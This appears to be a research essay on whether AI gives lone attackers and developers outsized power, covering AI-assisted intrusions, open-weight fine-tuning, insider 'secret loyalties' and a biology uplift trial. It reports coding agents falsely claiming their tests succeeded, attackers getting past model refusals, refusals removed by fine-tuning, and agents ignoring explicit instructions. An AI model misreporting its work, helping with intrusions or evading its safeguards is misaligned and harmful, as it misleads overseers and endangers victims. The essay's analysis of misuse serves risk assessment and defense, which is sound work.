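It is also less certain that one person built VoidLink than that an AI wrote the code. In January, Check Point wrote that a single individual was "likely" in charge. Check Point Research (2026) dropped the word "likely" in a later digest of threats seen in January and February, and attributed VoidLink to a single developer. The Hacker News (2026) had been more careful, describing sole authorship as an assessment. A second company, Elastic, later obtained source code and scripts for the parts that hide VoidLink inside the operating system, and examined the code independently. Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink* calls Check Point's evidence for AI authorship compelling,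 but relies on Check Point for its account of the developer's working methods.

Nobody had seen VoidLink infect a victim when Check Point reported it. As of January 2026, it was evidence of what one person could build, but there was no evidence that it had caused damage.

The security company Sophos found a second development project when a strange machine appeared on a customer's account and set off alarms. Someone was using the machine to test whether malware could get past three well-known security products, including Sophos's own. Sophos analysts recovered the project's files and described them in *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*. Several AI agents, one of them running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, divided the work. They read published security research, wrote code, ran tests and kept records, and produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques.

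The agents first reported that most attempts failed. After further rounds, they reported that almost everything worked, but the recorded test output did not necessarily support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. Coding agents often overstate their success to legitimate users too. An attacker who relies on a false report of success may be detected by a security product.

People also reviewed the work throughout. Sophos concluded that the AI had mainly coordinated and sped up an ordinary engineering cycle directed by humans. It did not say whether the attacker was one person, so this may not be a case of a lone attacker. Sophos linked the project to known ransomware attacks and data theft, so whoever was behind it probably had criminal experience before using the AI agents. In a wider report, Sophos (2026) judged that AI was making attacks faster and found only limited evidence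 of entirely new types of attack.

### A novice with 14 victims

The clearest case of an unskilled attacker came to light in June 2026. The owner of a hacked server had copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine, then passed them to OALABS, a small group of malware researchers. The intruder had installed two coding agents on the server, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and their logs were intact. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, with records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

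The attacker typed short, vague instructions, and Claude did most of the remaining work. It looked for exposed systems, identified likely weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. It also wrote reports estimating what the stolen data might be worth. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the researchers thought the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that the attacker seemed to lack.

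The AI companies' safeguards rarely got in his way. OALABS found nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, fewer than one per hundred sessions, and he got past most of them. The models were at least a generation old by then. One of the researchers argued against making the models refuse more, because honest security testers ask for similar things and he often ran into refusals himself. The researchers also expected attackers to switch to more permissive models if refusals became stricter.

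He made basic mistakes. He ran his agents on somebody else's server, where the owner could find everything. He asked Claude to help with his resume, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

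It is unclear from the logs whether he made any money. He asked for ways to profit from the data and eventually got a list, and BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reported an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The intrusions harmed the companies even if he earned nothing. The agents helped him much more with breaking in than with making a profit or staying anonymous.

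He did have some skill. He used a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, and his files contained other stolen installations, so he apparently had a routine for taking them over. He may have learned that from an AI, since Claude took part in the theft of the developer's copy, according to the logs. Still, he put his resume into the same account he used for his crimes, so he is about as close to a true novice as we are likely to find in this kind of evidence.

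In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, compared logs from many attackers and found that how much they got out of AI varied widely, depending largely on their existing skill. Novices could build malicious tools that worked, but the tools did little and the novices could seldom improve them.

One of these novices was building a program to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. He didn't understand the code. After building the basic version, the model began objecting to his requests, and he had to argue with it over every repair. Another operator, who knew a lot about email but little about programming, had the AI build a system for sending bulk email. The signatures that prove where a message came from failed every day throughout the recorded period, and in many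 sessions the AI was repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. A third, whom Talos rated as a junior to intermediate security tester, used an AI-built tool to try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without getting in.

Experienced operators did far better. One toolkit that Talos examined ran whole intrusions without human help for several months and broke into a series of organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

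This is the best evidence so far that AI amplifies existing skill more than it makes up for a lack of it, but part of the pattern may come from how Talos judged skill. Talos had no independent record of anyone's ability. It relied on the questions people asked and the quality of what they built, and it counted faulty code as a sign of a weak developer. An analyst who infers low skill from poor results will naturally find the two together. The novice with 14 victims also shows that an attacker doesn't need good software if the targets are badly defended.

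### Attackers in the middle

Most of the lone attackers in these reports had some skill but were not experts. They knew how to run a fraud or find a target, and they used AI to do the engineering.

The most closely observed lone attacker is a Russian-speaking man who calls himself "bandcampro." Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, published in May 2026, describes how he ran a political Telegram channel for five years and gathered about 17,000 subscribers. The report says he began using AI in September 2025 to automate the channel's posts and to help with fraud and password theft. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published that July, is based on 200 session logs from a month of his work in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal.

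The attacker also ran a small botnet, a group of hijacked computers under a single controller. Its eight machines were in a dental clinic and gave him access to the clinic's database. He told the AI agent in plain Russian what he wanted, and it queried the machines for him. When security software began to block his connections, he asked the agent to move the whole operation to a new server.

The six minutes in Trend Micro's title are the time from his instruction at 12:42 until the new server was running, but none of the hijacked computers had connected to it by then. He took a break, learned of the problem when he returned at 14:20, shut down the old server on the AI's advice, and had all the machines connected again at 15:22. The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, including his break. That is still quick, and he did none of the debugging himself.

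Trend Micro calculated that the attacker wrote 11 percent of the text in the logs and the AI wrote 89 percent. It also said the AI wrote twelve times as many words as he did, although 89 to 11 is about eight to one. Neither ratio measures who contributed more, because a one-line instruction can produce a page of code, and word counts don't reflect decisions such as the attacker's choice of the dental clinic as a target.

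Trend Micro also wrote that before AI, an operation like this would have meant hiring someone with years of specialized experience, but it judged the code simple enough for an experienced developer to write within a day. If both claims are true, the AI saved him from having to find and pay a criminal programmer for about a day's work, and for help whenever something broke. That is useful to a man working alone, but it falls far short of giving him a power that only large gangs had before.

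Outside the botnet, his results were mixed. The AI's password guesses got him into a few website administration pages. When he tried to exploit a collection of stolen passwords, the session grew too long, the model lost track of the task, and the attempt failed. The model refused his request for a program that would spread by itself through a network. When he couldn't get past a refusal, he moved on to other work.

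AI providers can see how such people use their tools because they can monitor accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. He may have attacked at least 17 organizations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped him get into networks, sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not report that anyone paid.

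The attacker had given the agent a file of his preferred methods, which suggests that he already knew how to do the work. Anthropic wrote that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. Elsewhere in the report, it made a stronger claim, that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have required years of training.

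In another case, Oasis Security (2026) analyzed files from an attacker's servers and concluded that a single person had used Claude in intrusions against Mexican government bodies and collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

A year after its first extortion case, Anthropic reported a lone attacker with political motives. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French speaker who targeted European political parties, news outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations on his list. Against at least four of them, he used an attack he had developed with Claude, which exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. He took about 140,000 records from one company, including data on people's political opinions.

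He then built a search engine for personal data, combining the data he had taken with tens of millions of entries from older leaks. He put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of the movement he opposed. The harm is plain and hard to undo, because people can't make their votes private again the way they can change a stolen password. The search engine is also the product that best fits the worry about a single developer, since it was a proper piece of software, with tests and an administrator's attention to detail, and according to Anthropic one person made it.

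Anthropic presents the attacker as a low-level activist whom AI turned into an advanced threat, but does not show how skilled he was beforehand. Someone who has a fast scanner built to his own design and keeps a campaign going for a month on stolen access keys may well have already been a competent programmer. If so, he should be grouped with VoidLink's developer rather than the novice.

### Compared with what?

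None of these investigators could watch the same person work without AI, so every statement about uplift depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The estimates are thin:

| Case | What the person seems to have brought | Nearest thing to a comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| VoidLink | Existing code, a design, and the judgment to test it | A 30-week plan that the AI wrote |
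| The novice | Persistence and stolen copies of Claude | None |
| bandcampro | Years of experience in online deception | Trend Micro's estimate of a day for an experienced developer |
| The 2025 extortionist | Written notes on his preferred methods | Anthropic's judgment that it would have been slower and harder |
| The French-speaking activist | A cause and a list of targets, perhaps programming skill | Anthropic's judgment that it would have taken a team |

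Even the judgments can be unreliable. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that "even just a year ago" campaigns against many victims like these would have needed many skilled operators. But its August 2025 report described one man who used Claude to help run an extortion campaign that may have hit at least 17 organizations in a month. Either the change came earlier than Anthropic claimed in 2026, or the 2025 case was less impressive than it sounded.

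The companies also have reasons to make the threat sound large. Security firms sell protection, and Trend Micro's account of bandcampro leads into its products. When an AI developer reports dangerous misuse, it advertises how capable its models are and how closely it watches them, but it also admits that its product helped to rob hospitals. The specific facts in these reports, such as dates, counts and recovered files, deserve more trust than the general claims at the top. Some of the most useful facts also weaken the company's headline claim, such as Trend Micro's timeline or Anthropic's remark that the attacks were familiar and relied on stolen passwords and outdated software.

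Selection bias is a harder problem because closer reading can't correct it. VoidLink's developer left a directory open, the novice left his logs on a stranger's server, and Talos built its whole collection from files that attackers had failed to clean up. Check Point Research warned that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces. Careless attackers are therefore overrepresented in the record, and they are probably less skilled than the rest, so the known cases can't show what share of all attackers are novices.

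The second gap, on the opposite side, is people who asked an AI for help with an attack, failed and gave up. They usually have no victims and attract no investigator, and leaving them out makes the tools look more useful to beginners than they are. Anthropic can see attackers even if they make no mistakes on their own machines, but only if they use its models, and it acknowledged that it picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones. People who run open-weight models at home don't appear in any company's account logs.

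Even with those caveats, the evidence that AI speeds up attackers is strong. Independent investigators found this in different places and with different models, and most of them worked from the attackers' own files or logs. There is less evidence that AI can substitute for skill, but the idea is no longer hypothetical. One disorganized young man got into 14 companies with instructions a few words long, and it would be surprising if he were the only one. He and more skilled attackers mostly used security gaps that someone had left open, so how much others like him can do will depend heavily on whether defenders use the same tools to find those gaps first.

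## Can one person build a dangerous AI system?

The lone attackers in these cases used AI models that large companies had built. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, claim more broadly that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what once took teams of experts and a lot of money. If that extends to building AI systems, a developer with flawed values wouldn't need to get past any company's safeguards, because his own system would have none.

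A single developer has three routes to a dangerous AI system: training a capable model from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, or building an agent on top of an existing model. Training from scratch can cost many millions of dollars, while building an agent can cost about a thousand.

### Training a model from scratch

The main barrier to training is *compute*, the computing power a training run uses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate of at least $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Those figures are old, and leading developers now publish very little that could be used to estimate newer ones. Spending has clearly kept rising. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds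 of billions of dollars in data center investment.

Training a model well behind the leaders costs much less than training a leading one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The newer model took about the same training compute and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. If hardware provides 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, GPT-3's $4.6 million of compute would have cost about $1.2 million by 2025. That covers one successful training run, but not failed experiments, data or staff. A rich person could afford the run, unlike the novice who broke into 14 companies.

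Compute is a much weaker barrier to specialized models. Pilz and his co-authors note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. At GPT-3's price per calculation, that would be roughly $5,000. Someone who can't afford to train a chatbot might therefore be able to afford to train a biological design tool, if they had the data and knew how.

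### How fast the price falls

Training gets cheaper because hardware improves and because developers learn to get the same result with fewer calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the hardware improvement at about 1.3 times a year. The rate at which developers reduce the calculations needed matters far more, but nobody knows it well.

The usual figure for it is 3 times a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge mass of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached about 6. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that each model's score follows

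*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is capability and *F* is training compute. The number *k* says how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with less compute, by a factor of e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. Ho and his co-authors estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, which gives 5.9.

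The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. Lowering *k* to 0.12, the value estimated from one family of Meta's Llama models, would double the result to about 12 even if Δ*b* stayed the same. The estimated range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Its author took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, fitted a line through those that had reached it with the least compute. The slopes showed the compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average, with a median of 16. For the next year, the author forecast a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

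Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI figure describes *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly somebody can reproduce an existing capability, and it includes later stages of training that the older figure leaves out. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a single developer, who mostly needs to reproduce what others have already built. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

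But the evidence for 60 times a year is thin. Epoch AI warns that people fit such trend lines to only a few models, and that the method has occasionally produced rates like 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes cheap new models look better than they are. The Epoch essay estimates about 10 times a year, probably between 2 and 50, and acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

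Suppose that training a model with some particular capability costs $100 million today, and that hardware goes on improving by 1.3 times a year alongside the algorithms. The estimates then lead to very different futures:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $6.6 million | 3.4 | 6.8 |
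| 6 times | $1.6 million | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 16 times | $230,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | $16,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

All four rows assume that small training runs gain as much from better algorithms as large ones do, and this may be false. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time to see how much each had contributed. They could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times.

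Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more in larger training runs. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced the older LSTM. It needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to perform as well in a small experiment, and about a twenty-sixth in one 30 times larger. A 100-fold gain over eleven years averages only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of our $100 million capability would take more than 13 years to fall to $10,000.

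That rate is probably too low for a determined individual. Gundlach's largest experiments were tiny, and even $10,000 buys well over a thousand times more compute than they used. Gundlach's team had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of large models, and their experiments leave out most of the gains from better data. The 2024 study that produced the figure of 3 also looked for a similar effect and found it negligible.

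One of those gains, *distillation*, is especially useful to developers who are catching up. It involves training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's ability for about 3 percent of the compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for the possibility that techniques like this cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones. Distillation only works if somebody has already trained the stronger model, so it makes catching up cheaper but doesn't help a developer overtake anybody.

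### The leaders get there first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given capability costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more capability each year, which helps developers with any budget. In the second row of the table, a capability that costs $100 million now costs $10,000 after four and a half years. A company that still spends $100 million then gets what would cost $1 trillion today.

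They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, all of whom want some "Capability X". The large developer reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the other two have moved on to more advanced capabilities. The real gap is wider because the largest developers also keep raising their budgets and don't share their best methods.

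A large developer is likely to discover dangerous capabilities before anyone working alone does, and can warn people or build defenses while it still has a better model. For example, it can use its model to look for software flaws before a lone developer has a model that can find them.

Having a more capable model helps much less when a weaker one is already good enough to do the damage. For example, Pilz and his co-authors note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that even the richest laboratory in the world could hardly do better than a student.

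Their argument covers only people who train their own models, and anyone who downloads open weights skips the wait.

### Adapting an open-weight model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to find out how much more dangerous a determined person could make a model after downloading it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security.

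The study considered an adversary who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars. Few people working alone fit that description, so its results are closer to an upper limit on what a single developer could have done with this model in 2025.

OpenAI first set out to remove the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Answers that complied with unsafe requests received high scores. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little or none of its general ability. This was the easy part, and others have long published "uncensored" versions of open models, so a single developer may only have to download one.

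For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it practice material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. The trained model scored above the human expert baseline on some written questions about biological threats, but was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model from the same year, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

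The extra training hardly helped in computer security. The researchers used 264 practice puzzles like those in hacking competitions. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In the harder tests, the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish in a simulated network. No model, including o3, completed any of these tests without hints.

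OpenAI calls its threshold for concern High. In biology, this means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not taken the model to High in either field, and the company then released it.

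OpenAI was judging its own product, and its comparison with rival open models has gaps. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models or give most of them a browser, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger increase in risk than it was, because the existing risk was higher than the scores suggest. The researchers also didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a patient adversary might. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

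Wallace and colleagues also explain where the improvements came from, which matters more for a single developer than the totals do. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, the steps an amateur can most easily copy. The expensive specialist training added less, and in computer security it added almost nothing. On this evidence, a lone adversary mostly gets the abilities that the publisher built into the model, so the danger depends heavily on how capable the model was at release.

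OpenAI's reassuring finding about gpt-oss doesn't show that newer open-weight models are safe. The maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss usually failed at hacking for ordinary reasons: it wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, or gave up on promising approaches. A better general model fixes these problems without any malicious fine-tuning, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so each new one needs its own worst-case test.

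According to Bengio's report, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Once an open-weight model is that capable, anyone can remove its safeguards.

Small increases in risk can also add up over a series of releases. OpenAI argued partly from marginal risk, the risk a tool adds beyond what people could already do. If each new open model scores 3 points above the last, every publisher can truthfully say that the increase is small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and his co-authors warn about this and advise publishers to look at the absolute level of risk too. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

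A reckless developer can do damage this way without meaning to. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers can make it misbehave far more broadly, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A developer who trains a model on bad financial advice, for example, and never tests it on anything else might release a product with faults he doesn't know about.

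### Building an agent

The cheapest approach is to use an existing model without modifying it. The developer connects it to tools, writes its instructions and lets it run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harmless version of this that gives an idea of the price. They put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 into OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that keeps a model working in a loop with access to tools, and gave two such agents six days and a $3,000 model budget each. One agent spent just over $1,000 and the other about $1,200, not including the rent of the chips on which they ran their experiments.

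Almost anyone who can write instructions can turn an existing model into a dangerous agent, as the break-ins of the past year show. Someone who runs the agent on an open-weight model avoids a provider's monitoring, but he has to find the hardware and is limited to models he can download.

Written rules were a poor way to control these agents, which ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for outside reviews and how long their papers could be. Exceeding a page limit is harmless, but a careless developer might rely on the same kind of instruction to keep an agent away from other people's computers.

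### Can AI do the research for him?

Wallace and colleagues assumed that their adversary was an expert. If an AI agent can supply the expertise, many more people can take the second route, and perhaps the first.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving each agent one question. The researchers who wrote the papers supplied the questions and graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

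Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. None of the fifteen rounds of self-review produced an acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One human reviewer compared the reasoning in the paper he graded to proof by example.

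The agents did much better at the engineering. They rented chips, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to step in only for a bug in OpenClaw, some logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and his co-authors plan to test some of them, so the finding about judgment may soon be out of date.

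For misuse the division between engineering and judgment is less comforting than it sounds. A malicious developer doesn't need an original idea that would impress a conference. He can take a published method, choose a score to raise and let the agent work on it, and agents are at their best on tasks of that kind. Kirgis and his co-authors list several cases in which agents beat human baselines at improving a fixed measure, among them one on how fast a small language model can be trained. They also mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to fine-tune a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. (They add that the 81-page safety document for the model doesn't mention this.)

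Agents probably lower the skill a person needs to adapt an existing model. Paying for compute is a separate problem, which better software may not solve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what happens if better algorithms help only in large runs. Automated researchers could then find excellent methods but gain little until somebody bought the chips to use them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

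The opposing view is that automated AI researchers might improve AI through software alone, with each generation building a better one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that hardware limits would then no longer prevent AI from quickly becoming very powerful. If this happened, though, it would probably start at a large company, because each automated researcher needs chips to run on, and a company with a hundred thousand chips has an enormous advantage over one person with eight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises a possibility that could help smaller developers. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute might develop methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today.

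### The person who already has the compute

These costs don't stop someone who works at a leading laboratory. He may have access to the chips, the training software and the weights of a model that outsiders can't download. If he copies the weights and leaves, he can adapt a far stronger model than gpt-oss. An employee wouldn't have to break in, unlike the competitors, states and major terrorist groups that Pilz and colleagues mainly worried about.

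He could also stay and change the model itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger of *secret loyalties*, where the leaders of an AI project build a system that behaves normally for everyone else but secretly serves them. If governments, armies and companies came to depend on that system, a very small group, or even one person, might use it to seize power. This scenario assumes AI that is more capable than people in most fields, so it is a forecast, and there is no recorded case of it.

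A developer might easily hide the cost of fine-tuning a model to favor somebody. Spending $1 million on it would take 1 percent of a $100 million training budget, and a smaller share of a larger one. The developer might need much less, since this is a different task from teaching a model new biology.

At present, colleagues are the main obstacle to one developer building a dangerous AI system. Training a leading model takes many people, and some of them look at the data, the code and the results. A reckless insider who wants to skip a safety test faces the same obstacle if someone else has to approve the release. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will weaken this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. AI agents could also replace a developer's colleagues inside a laboratory as they take over the work of training new models.

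If three employees independently review every change to a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden loyalty, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Three copies of an AI reviewer that is as good as each employee would tend to miss the same things, so the chance that all three miss the loyalty could be close to 20 percent. That chance would be even higher if the insider had helped train the reviewer.

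## Do AI tools bring a biological weapon within one person's reach?

The attackers and developers described so far did all their work on computers. A design for a toxin or a virus is also only information, which AI tools can help produce, but turning it into a weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time. People who study AI and biology disagree mostly about how much of that work the tools can shorten.

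### From a design to a weapon

A coding agent can usually detect a fault in its program within seconds and try again, but a beginner in a laboratory may wait days for cells to grow before discovering that an experiment has failed, and then may not know why. Much laboratory skill is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by watching and practicing and find it hard to put into words. Failed attempts use up materials, and a mistake with a dangerous organism could infect the person doing the work.

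Defenders face delays too. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and one company had designed a vaccine within days. Britain, the first Western country to vaccinate the public, started in December. AI could have saved very little of that time, because trials and manufacturing took most of the year. Meanwhile, a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker.

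These are good reasons to think that biology favors attack, but they apply to an attacker who already has a working weapon, and most of those who tried to get one failed.

General models such as Claude and ChatGPT can explain methods and suggest why an experiment went wrong, so they mostly help people who lack knowledge. Biological design tools are most useful to people who can already make and test new molecules. An AI agent could combine both kinds of tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several design tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to laboratory automation. The brief describes this as a possibility and cites no attack of this kind.

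### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters.

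Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks produced anything dangerous. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and the judges didn't know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

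| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At these success rates, it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't exclude the rough doubling that the researchers expected.

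After seeing how few people had finished, Hong's team added a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners can do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with AI, with a plausible range of 15 to 52. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. Participants with AI also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

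In the same model, the estimated ratio for the core sequence was 1.32, lower than the 1.42 for a single task, presumably because people who can do one task can often do the next. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would therefore overstate the effect, suggesting that AI nearly triples the chance of completing three.

The internet-only column shows that five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, which is also worrying. However, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real work. No participant had to obtain the materials or combine the separate steps into one project. A person working alone would have to do both, and would want to avoid being noticed.

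AI helped least where its answers were wrong. In one task the models often named the wrong materials, so the AI group submitted its first orders sooner, but they were correct no more often than the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn much of this work by watching. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

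The better models of late 2026 should name the right materials more often than the models tested, but they may do little for someone who can't handle the equipment. Hong and colleagues suggest that help for novices may depend on new interfaces, such as augmented reality, and warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't use it outside the sessions. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic has since said that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 couldn't meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and that its newer models are much more capable.

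By October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also covers beginners, but only on computer tasks. It notes that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants, so the Cambridge trial is a large improvement despite its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Cambridge trial, but the researchers registered their main question in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

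### What developers say about their own models

*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a December 2024 literature review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere found no immediate risk from the models available at the time. But five months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

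In the system cards it published with its models in 2026, Anthropic used two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy a *known* chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a *novel* one. Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, but concluded that even Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

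The first threshold is more relevant to a single developer, who has no well-resourced team. Treating a model as past CB-1 is partly a precaution, because nobody has tested the claim from start to finish. Such a test would mean helping beginners make a weapon.

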